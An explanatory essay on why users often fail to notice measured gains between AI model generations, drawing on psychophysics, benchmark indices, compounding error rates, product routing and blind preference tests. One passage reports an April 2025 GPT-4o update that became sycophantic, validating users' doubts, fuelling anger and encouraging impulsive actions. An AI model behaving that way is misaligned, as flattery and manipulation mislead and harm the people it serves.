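# Can People Notice When AI Models Improve? Perceiving and Measuring the Gap Between Model Generations

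## What it means for an AI model to improve, and for a person to notice

AI companies release new language models every few months. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text of its own. Most people use one through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. New models usually score higher than old ones on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, yet many users report seeing little change. Researchers measure the gap between models with tests, votes and statistical scales. What a person can perceive is a separate question, which psychologists were studying long before computers existed.

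Steve Jones gave an example of such a report in *Today's AI* (October 2026), a post on his blog for database administrators. He looked back over four versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5, and found them "the same to me". He accepted that the model had improved by "benchmarks and measures", but he could not find much difference in his own work, where any of the versions might return a great answer or a poor one.

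The measured improvement is substantial. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scores 142.3, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) 146.9 and Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) 153.4. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), so the 11-point gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is more than half the gap between those two models. The error ranges of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 do not overlap, although those of neighbouring versions do.

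Sonnet 5 followed in June 2026, and Anthropic called it a "substantial improvement" on Sonnet 4.6 at agentic work, meaning long tasks in which the model plans, uses tools and acts with little supervision. Sonnet 5 also did better in an outside test of long professional tasks. Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* reports that it completed 39.9% of the management-consulting tasks on the first attempt, compared with 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6.

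Jones's account and the test results can both be right, because Anthropic and Mercor find the gain on large tasks, and Jones says he does not let the models work freely on those.

### Three claims that sound alike

The idea that a model can become much more capable without people noticing includes at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest claim is that people who ask a chatbot everyday questions do not notice when a better model replaces the old one. To test this, a researcher would look at what people ask, which model they have, and whether they report a change. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) gives some reason to believe the claim, reporting that nearly half of US adults use chatbots, most commonly for basic information search. But some people who seem to have missed an improvement have never tried the newer model, so they had no chance to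 notice it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cited in Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), observed that many people let one session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI.

A stronger claim is that an attentive person who sees both models' answers to the same question, without knowing which model wrote which, cannot pick the better one more often than by guessing. Only an experiment can establish this. Jones's post cannot, because he knew which model he was using, chose his own tasks and compared versions from memory over many months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports the opposite experience, that developers with early access preferred the model to its predecessor "by a wide margin", but it cannot settle the question either, because it is a company's account of its own product's testers. It does suggest that people who program with these models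 all day may notice improvements that Jones did not.

The strongest claim is that no human, however expert and patient, could judge the gain, because the work has gone beyond what people can evaluate. Human votes cannot test this claim, since it implies that they no longer track quality. Testing it requires results that do not depend on a judge's opinion, such as a program that runs, a computer-checked proof, or a game won, as with chess engines that beat every grandmaster.

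People often use evidence for the casual-use claim to support the other two claims, but they should not. If a million people ask for recipes and notice no difference, that tells us very little about what an accountant or a mathematician would notice in a careful comparison.

### What changes from one model to the next

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train it on a very large amount of text to predict each next piece from what came before. The resulting base model has a broad command of language and facts but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT. The company trains the base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training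 makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Much recent improvement comes from these later stages. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which presents the views of the leaders of the International AI Safety Report, notes that developers of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, with the largest advances on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists mathematics, programming, natural sciences and autonomous operation as the areas of greatest progress in that year's edition. Models still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting objects. Because the gains are uneven, two people using the same new model can see very different amounts of improvement.

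A model generation is a release that its developer presents as the successor to an earlier model, whatever its version number. Version numbers do not measure improvement, since a developer may call one release 4.6 and the next 5 for commercial reasons. Models also change without a new name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, and a user could easily have felt a difference without a new generation being released.

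A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Benchmarks distinguish models best in the middle of their range because, as Epoch AI points out, models of widely different ability get similar scores near 0% or 100%. Researchers call a test saturated once models reach the top. Jones suspects that the need for profit drives much of the excitement over benchmark results. His suspicion has some basis, since developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models for this reason. Developers may also publish only their flattering scores, and Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

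A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it properly. Capability varies by field, so even an accurate overall score leaves out a lot. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the pattern in its title when it compared Claude models with others that had the same general score.

### More capable is not more pleasant

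Besides a model's capability, people notice how fast it is, how much it writes, and whether it flatters them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how much users' liking for a model can differ from its quality. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished because the model had become sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

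Users in that trial favoured a version that its own developer soon judged to be worse. People can also dislike the manner of a more capable model, as some users did when GPT-5 came out a few months later. A vote for one answer over another therefore reflects both what the model can do and how it comes across.

### The just noticeable difference

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to sensations, call the smallest change a person can detect the just noticeable difference. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Heinrich Weber studied it with lifted weights and found that it is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting weight. If someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, they will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200.

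This threshold is statistical. The same person catches a given difference on one trial and misses it on the next, so experimenters run many trials and report a rate. In their standard procedure, the two-option forced choice, the subject gets two stimuli and has to say which is heavier or brighter, without the option of answering "I can't tell". That rule matters because a person shown a very dim light may truthfully report seeing nothing on every trial, yet reliably pick the light's position when forced to choose. Jones's "The same to me" is a similar report. It is good evidence about his experience but a poor guide to how he would score if he had to choose.

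Pure guessing gives 50% correct answers, and experimenters often set the threshold at 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, set out the usual mathematics, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Each time a person judges an item, the impression equals the item's true quality plus some random noise. The probability of preferring item A to item B is then

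P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / σ)

where q_A and q_B are the two true qualities, σ is the spread of the noise in the comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Setting σ to 1.4826 makes a difference of one unit correspond to a 75% preference. Two units give 91%, and no difference gives 50%.

The same formula gives 63% for half a unit. A difference of that size is below the conventional threshold, but a single judge could still distinguish it from luck after about a hundred comparisons. People don't make that many controlled comparisons when they switch to a new model.

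The analogy with weights is limited because a balance can settle which of two weights is heavier, but no such instrument can settle which of two pieces of advice is better when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk find this problem even with photographs. Anyone can see that an image with added noise differs from one with blur, but the two may be equally far from a perfect picture. For that reason, they prefer to speak of "just-objectionable differences" when they ask people about quality. They also note that preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a different aspect decides each comparison.

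A 102-gram weight is heavier than a 100-gram weight every time someone lifts the pair, but two models may give equally good answers to nine questions and differ greatly on the tenth. The just noticeable difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 therefore depends on the judge and the set of tasks.

### Existence, perceptibility and size

Whether two models differ, how much they differ, and whether someone can notice the difference are separate questions, and the answer to one can be misleading about the others.

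Answers can differ in quality without people reacting to them differently. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice from four language models for people facing abuse through technology. Experts rated 22 of the answers as perfect. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult they would find it. Their ratings differed significantly between models, but not between the answers experts considered perfect and the rest. Participants were evidently responding to something about the models, but it does not seem to have been what the experts were grading. However, nobody asked the participants which answer was better, and with only 22 perfect answers, the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

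Knowing that people can perceive a difference tells us little about its size. Suppose that all thirty judges in a blind comparison prefer the newer model. The difference clearly exists and people perceive it, but Thurstone's formula puts the most likely gap at infinity, because a unanimous vote sets no upper limit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk have to assume that real gaps are finite to get a usable number. Side-by-side judgements measure the gap well only when judges sometimes disagree, so they work poorly for two models that are far apart.

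### How the claim became public

Garrison Lovely's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025), which TIME published on 8 January, gave the claim its recent public form. Many people at the time thought AI had stalled. The programmer Simon Willison's *19th December 2024* (2024) described a "new dominant narrative" in which making models bigger had stopped working. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers, and reported large gains on several of the hardest technical tests.

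Lovely had already drafted his essay, and in a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he recalls expecting to have to rewrite it because o3's results would surely end the talk of a slowdown. Most big news sites did not mention the results. Lovely himself had written in June 2024 that models had made only marginal improvements since GPT-4, but he says in the companion post that he now thinks this was wrong.

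Lovely argued that progress had moved to tasks most people never see. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts, and o3 then added another 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely wrote that most people would not notice because "they aren't doing graduate-level science work", and he worried that politicians would ignore a technology if they could not see it improving first-hand. Kelsey Piper's *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (2025) made a similar case about casual observers.

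This is the casual-use claim, and Lovely directly supports only half of it. The benchmark scores are good evidence that the models had improved. But he did not test whether anyone could tell the models apart, and relies instead on press coverage, which reflects editors' choices, and on the reasonable guess that people do not see gains in work they never do. As a supporting example, he also cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers which reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and Lovely added a note to his post. The benchmark results do not depend on that paper.

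Models have improved a great deal since the essay. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, o3 scores 147.1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161.0. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3's 25% was a startling result in December 2024. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three levels of difficulty and 88% on the fourth and hardest, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026.

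## How a real gain can stay invisible in everyday use

Few people ever ask a chatbot a FrontierMath question. Whether users notice a better model depends on what they ask, how often they check the reply, and which model the company gives them. At least six causes can hide a gain, and several can act at once. Distinguishing them matters because who should notice an improvement, and what would make it visible, depends on the cause.

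### Easy requests

Users can't tell that a new model is better from a question the old one already answered well. Much of ordinary use probably consists of such questions. According to OpenAI, three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, finding information, or writing.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured how often a small model is good enough for everyday requests. Using real ChatGPT prompts, it compared the answers of models that can run on a high-end personal computer with those of a much larger model, with another language model as the judge. The best small model won or tied on 88.9% of the prompts. On reasoning questions with known answers, however, the best small model was right only 64.9% of the time, while three leading models reached 82.9% if each question went to whichever of them did best on it. The gap in capability was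 clear, but it mostly didn't show on everyday prompts.

Extra computation also doesn't improve results on easy work. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), GPT-5 answered 97% of basic mathematics questions correctly at both medium and high effort.

Suppose that in a blind comparison, two models answer 90% of someone's requests equally well, and the newer model is obviously better on the other 10%. The person guesses on the first group and is always right on the second, so they pick the newer model 55% of the time, far below the usual 75% threshold. Harder questions would help them tell the models apart, but practice at judging would not.

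### Rare errors

Suppose a new model raises the success rate per request from 95% to 98%. It makes 60% fewer errors, which most engineers would consider a big improvement. A user who sends 50 separate requests would see an average of 2.5 failures from the old model and 1 from the new one.

That difference is hard to tell from luck. If the user sends 50 requests to each model, there is about a 29% chance that the new model will fail at least as often as the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test, the user would need roughly 600 requests per model and a record of every failure. Rarer failures require even more requests. For failure rates around one in ten thousand, Hamilton (2026) estimates that a comparison would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

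Now suppose that the 50 requests are steps in one task, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The model finishes the task only if it gets every step right, so the probability of success is

P = p^50

where p is the success rate per step. For the old model this is 0.95^50, or about 8%. For the new model it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The three-point gain that was so hard to see in separate requests makes success on the long task more than four times as likely.

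*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 14 for the old model and 34 for the new one. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the length to about 69 steps.

Another experiment in the paper required almost no knowledge or planning. The model got a list of common words, each paired with a number, and on every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first addition almost perfectly, so they would have seemed equal to anyone who tested only one addition. But the larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

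The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the model never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning became more likely to err once the conversation contained their own earlier errors, though reasoning models did not. On more realistic tasks, the risk seems to fall as the task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent, a model that acts over many steps, has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. Hamilton reanalysed data of this kind and found that the risk declines. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which says the parameter governing the decline is typically about 0.6, where 1 would mean constant risk.

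Models repair some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within a few steps. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Some of that difference may be because the tasks with full recovery were easier.

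These complications change the numbers in the example a good deal:

| Assumption about the 50-step task | Old model (95% per step) | New model (98% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, no repair | 8% | 36% |
| Constant risk, half of errors repaired | 28% | 61% |
| Constant risk, 95% of errors repaired | 88% | 95% |
| Risk falls with a parameter of 0.6, no repair | 58% | 81% |

In every row, the gain on the long task is larger than three points. That gain becomes small only when the models repair nearly all of their errors. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired far fewer, although newer ones may do better. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study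 included only failed runs, these figures do not give a general repair rate, but they show that having the evidence is often not enough for agents to correct an error.

A better model may also be better at recovering from its errors, which would widen the gap further. On tasks where all three models they compared made errors, Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. The pattern can reverse when a model has only its own reasoning to check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which the strongest of three models corrected 16.7% of its errors and the weakest 26.8%. I suspect differences in feedback explain why the two comparisons gave opposite results.

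 An agent that clicks the wrong button sees the wrong page, while a model that rereads its own argument sees nothing new.

### Small, frequent releases

Developers now replace models so often that each step can be too small to notice. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Paying users of the ordinary chat mode got a revised GPT-5.6 Sol in August and a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in November (MacRumors, 2026). GPT-6 Sol came out between those two updates, in October (News Wire, *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026). Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* (2025) argued that progress felt slower because releases were so frequent, and that "lots of small steps make for big change."

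Thurstone's formula shows how a real gain can go unnoticed from one release to the next. If each of six releases improves quality by 0.4 units, a judge prefers the newer of two neighbouring models only 61% of the time, but prefers the sixth release to the starting model 95% of the time.

Weber's law gives the same result for weights. If a person needs a 2% difference to notice a change, ten successive increases of 1% will each pass unnoticed, although the final weight is more than 10% above the first. Because the threshold is proportional to the weight, a heavier weight needs a larger increase for the change to be noticeable. Each model generation might likewise need a bigger improvement than the last to make the same impression, but the example of weights doesn't establish this.

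The size of a proportional change depends on what is counted. When success rises from 95% to 98%, the number of good answers grows by about 3%, while the number of bad ones falls by 60%. By Weber's law, a user who attends to the good answers should barely notice the improvement, while one who attends to the bad ones should notice it easily. Answer quality also lacks the true zero and agreed unit that weight has, so Weber's law is a useful analogy here but cannot supply a threshold for AI models.

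Research on slow change blindness gives more direct evidence that people can miss a large change when it happens gradually. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour. Only 43 of 198 observers reported noticing the change. When asked for the couch's current colour, people tended to choose one from earlier in the sequence, and their error grew as the change went on. Frey and Whitney conclude that the visual system blends what a person saw recently into what they see now.

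These experiments only loosely resemble everyday use of AI models. The observers watched one object continuously and did not know that it could change, whereas a chatbot user returns over months and may read about every release. Switching models is more like ordinary change blindness, which usually depends on an interruption. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* explains that people can miss an object disappearing if the whole scene briefly goes blank. A chatbot user also has a gap between the old model and the new one and has to compare them from memory. However, these experiments tested vision and do not show that people judge text in the same way.

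If daily users missed the gain because it came in small steps, someone who returns after two years away should quickly see it, but that person will also see little change if the requests are too easy to show the difference.

### Errors the user does not see

An invented citation looks just like a real one until someone looks it up. Suppose the old model invents a citation in 5% of its answers, the new model does so in 2%, and a user checks one answer in ten. The user would find an error about once in 200 requests with the old model and once in 500 with the new one. Few people would notice that change, even though the new model avoids most of the errors they would have missed.

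The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that in an internal OpenAI evaluation on finance, medicine and law questions, the share of responses with at least one factual error was about 62% lower for GPT-5.6 Luna and 68% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. People who ask such questions because they don't know the answers would have difficulty noticing this improvement.

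Software has the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's programming tool, Claude Code, that got past human reviewers and automated tests. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code, along with the surrounding code needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A programmer who did not know about the bug would have taken Opus 4.6's review as a sign that the code was fine.

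In these cases, someone could find the error by checking, unlike errors that even experts cannot detect. Anyone with an answer key would see the gain at once, but without one, the gain may appear only later, when a project runs into less trouble, and the user may never connect that with the model.

### Routers, defaults and free tiers

Sometimes users never use the stronger model, because a chatbot runs on several models and the company decides which one answers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. In December 2025 the company removed this automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that GPT-5.2 Instant became their default. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users*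 (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to only 7%.

News Wire reported that in October 2026 paying users got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The Decoder's writer found the quality gap between the previous generation's tiers "hard to miss", but thought that many people do not realise it exists because they assume ChatGPT is a single thing. OpenAI replied that the free model was still better than the previous free model. Both claims can be true, in which case a free user may see a smaller improvement than the headlines describe.

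Even paying subscribers do not always get the strongest model. TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* noted that GPT-6 was at first unavailable in the ordinary chat mode. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the strongest version, GPT-6 Astra, is available in chat only on the more expensive plans. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance drop automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI (2026) also told some subscribers that a default setting in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, might now give them GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

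A model with a new name may also be little more capable than an older one, so a user who sees no difference between them may be right. 凤凰网's *OpenAI免费开放GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Sol scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol in a combined ranking.

Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, can also hide part of its capability. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some subscribers to other Claude products could not choose their effort level.

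That episode is also evidence that users notice some changes. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort only slightly less intelligent, yet users soon complained that Claude Code felt worse, and the company reversed the change in April. Two other faults arose during the same period, so the complaints do not measure the effect of effort alone. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

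A product can hide a gain by giving the user a weaker model or a lower effort setting. The same person might notice the gain immediately after choosing the stronger model and a higher effort setting, so the problem in this case is not their perception.

### Rising expectations and harder requests

People judge a model against what they have come to expect. In *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, written for his newsletter Obsolete after the launch of GPT-5, Lovely argued that critics were comparing it with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on one combined set of benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69, but users were already used to most of that improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived. Lovely's evidence comes mainly from news coverage, so it is better evidence of how journalists compared the models than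 of how ordinary users did.

Users may also respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Suppose the old model succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones, and the new model on 98% and 85%. With the old model, one request in ten was hard, so 7.5% of requests failed. With the new model, the user makes half of all requests hard, and 8.5% fail. The user sees slightly more failures even though the model has improved on both kinds of work.

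This example is hypothetical, and showing how common the pattern is would require records of what the same people asked over time. Researchers could test for it by having users take their new requests back to the old model. Users should quickly notice that the old model does worse, even if they had never noticed the improvement.

### Is a gain useful if nobody notices it?

One could object that a gain nobody notices doesn't make a model more useful, because people use these models to get things done, and a higher test score doesn't help them if their work goes no better.

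If two models both answer an easy request well, such as one for a recipe, the better model adds nothing and may be slower. The Decoder, writing about the end of the GPT-5 router for free users, noted that reasoning models can take several minutes and that most users do not want to wait. The weaker model was probably more useful to many of them.

The objection is weaker when errors have consequences that the user cannot trace. Someone who gets correct medical information benefits from it without learning that the previous model would have got it wrong. Small gains also add up across users. If a million people each make 50 requests and have 1.5 fewer failures on average, there are 1.5 million fewer failures in total, even though hardly any of those people could show that the model had improved.

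Everyday impressions are an especially poor guide to a model's improvement on long tasks. Suppose two people switch from a model that gets 95% of questions or steps right to one that gets 98% right. One asks separate questions and may never notice the difference. The other gives the model ten tasks, each with 50 steps that must all succeed, and can expect three or four tasks to succeed, up from about one. Even the second person could miss the gain at first. If they try one task on each model, there is a 59% chance that both attempts will fail.

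Sinha and colleagues make this argument in economic terms. Employers often pay people for their time, so if an agent's value also depends on the length of the work it can finish, tests with short questions will understate what an improvement is worth. That worth still depends on the consequences of failure. If a user can easily check the result and try again, raising the success rate from 8% to 36% cuts the average number of attempts from about 13 to fewer than 3. If a failure is serious or hard to detect, a model that fails almost two times in three may be no more usable than one that nearly always fails.

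## What people noticed when new models came out

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after promising its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet." Within hours, people on forums were complaining that it was colder, less creative and more robotic than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired at the launch. The company restored GPT-4o as an option a day later. Two weeks after the launch, VentureBeat described the reception as a user revolt.

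These users had noticed a difference, but it is harder to say whether they could notice an improvement. They knew which model they were using, many were angry at losing the old one, and probably few of them tried the kind of work GPT-5 was best at. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a benchmark of real programming tasks, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o.

### Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, since GPT-4 had been such a clear advance on GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two steps on measures including the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

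The second multiple is smaller mainly because less time had passed. GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year in both periods.

Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores, but it couldn't use the same tests for both steps because, by the time GPT-5 came out, models had saturated most of the tests on which GPT-3 had meaningful scores. OpenAI's o3 got 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini got 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. For each step, Epoch AI therefore chose tests that people in AI were citing at the time and that the older model had scored poorly on. This left each new model plenty of room to improve, so both steps were likely to look dramatic. Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice of tests was subjective, but the time-horizon comparison does not depend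 on it.

If the two steps were about equally fast, the releases in between help explain why the second felt smaller. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4, but people who had been using o3 already had 21 of those points. Most free users had never used a reasoning model, so they had more to gain, but only when the router sent their prompts to one.

### A blind test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

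An anonymous developer made a website where people could compare GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which was which. Visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and picked the one they preferred. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, they learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o.

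This is weak evidence about either model. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post their result, and they may have been more likely to post one that surprised them or supported their side of the argument. Luck also has a large effect on each result. Someone who guesses every time has a 41% chance of picking GPT-5 in at least 11 rounds out of 20, and a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same model in five rounds out of five.

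The test also left out much of what was new, because it used the version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering. The developer told both models to write briefly and without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which." People could apparently recognise the models from their layout, but this does not show whether they could recognise the better answer.

A near-even split can also hide strong preferences. According to VentureBeat, many developers liked GPT-5's directness and accuracy, while people who used chatbots for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation often still favoured GPT-4o. If half the voters chose GPT-5 80% of the time and the other half chose it 25% of the time, it would get 52.5% of the votes, which looks like guessing even though both groups have a clear preference.

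### GPT-4.5 and the question of taste

Six months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, whose improvements were supposed to be easier to feel than to measure. It was the company's largest model so far, and OpenAI had focused on more pretraining instead of reasoning. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" but said there was a magic to it.

Karpathy at first thought the step was roughly like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with everything about 20% better and no single leap to point at. He then published answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 to five prompts and asked the public to vote. A financial news article, *GPT-4.5*, gives the results:

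| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| The two models make fun of each other | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5 much better in subtle ways such as tone. But the voters don't seem to have been guessing, since even with only 100 voters, guessing would produce a split as uneven as 35 to 65 less than once in 200 polls. So on three of the prompts, people saw a difference and preferred the older model.

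Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* collected the argument over whether they were wrong. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said that many people are not good at recognising good writing, and the writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.5 had better taste than earlier models, yet he preferred GPT-4's answer on three of the five prompts, saying that both answers were bad in those cases. He also asked Claude to guess which model had written what, and its guesses looked random. Poems have no answer key, so it is hard to show that people who prefer GPT-4.5 have better taste without defining good taste as preferring GPT-4.5.

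The poll is weak evidence about the two models in general. Each prompt produced only one pair of answers, so more voters would have given Karpathy a better measure of how people judged those ten texts, but not of what the models would write next time. All five prompts also asked for humour or creative writing. Karpathy had turned to such informal tests, which he called "vibe checks", because he no longer trusted the benchmarks, but he now worried that they relied on small samples and allowed confirmation bias.

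In an even smaller test, TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* found the two models' poems about a rainy New York afternoon "amazingly similar". The reviewer slightly preferred GPT-4.5's, as did two of three friends in a blind comparison. If all three friends had been guessing, there would still have been a 50% chance that at least two would pick GPT-4.5's.

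OpenAI ran a more systematic comparison. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, human testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o on 63.2% of professional queries, and on 56.8% and 57.0% of queries in two other categories. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast and whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned against dismissing the 63%, because the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. Thurstone's formula puts these results on one scale, where a gap of 1 means that 75% of votes go to the newer model:

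| Comparison | Votes for the newer model | Size of the gap | Comparisons needed to tell it from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 70% | 0.78 | about 50 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, professional queries | 63.2% | 0.50 | about 110 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, other queries | about 57% | 0.26 | about 400 |

The last column is calculated for a standard significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap. All three gaps fall short of the usual threshold for a just noticeable difference, including the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which many people remember as a large improvement. Someone who compared a single pair of answers would have had a 30% chance of picking GPT-3.5. People who found GPT-4 obviously better had probably used it many times, or remembered a particular problem that only GPT-4 could solve.

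The 57% could come from a slight improvement on every query, or from a large gain on a few and none on the rest. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI's testers to have an "about the same" button, or to skip the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Either change would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Reactions on Reddit

Online discussion reflects the views of many more people than Karpathy's five prompts or the GPT-5 website, and it lets researchers study many releases in the same way. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from 20 AI forums, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to classify attitudes to the AI models mentioned as positive, neutral or negative. For each release, they compared posts about that company's models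 before and after the release date, using 46 days on each side for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic.

| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) | Prominent topics afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming with Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Losing GPT-4o, forced upgrades, broken workflows |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Elon Musk's politics |
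| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Outages, censorship |

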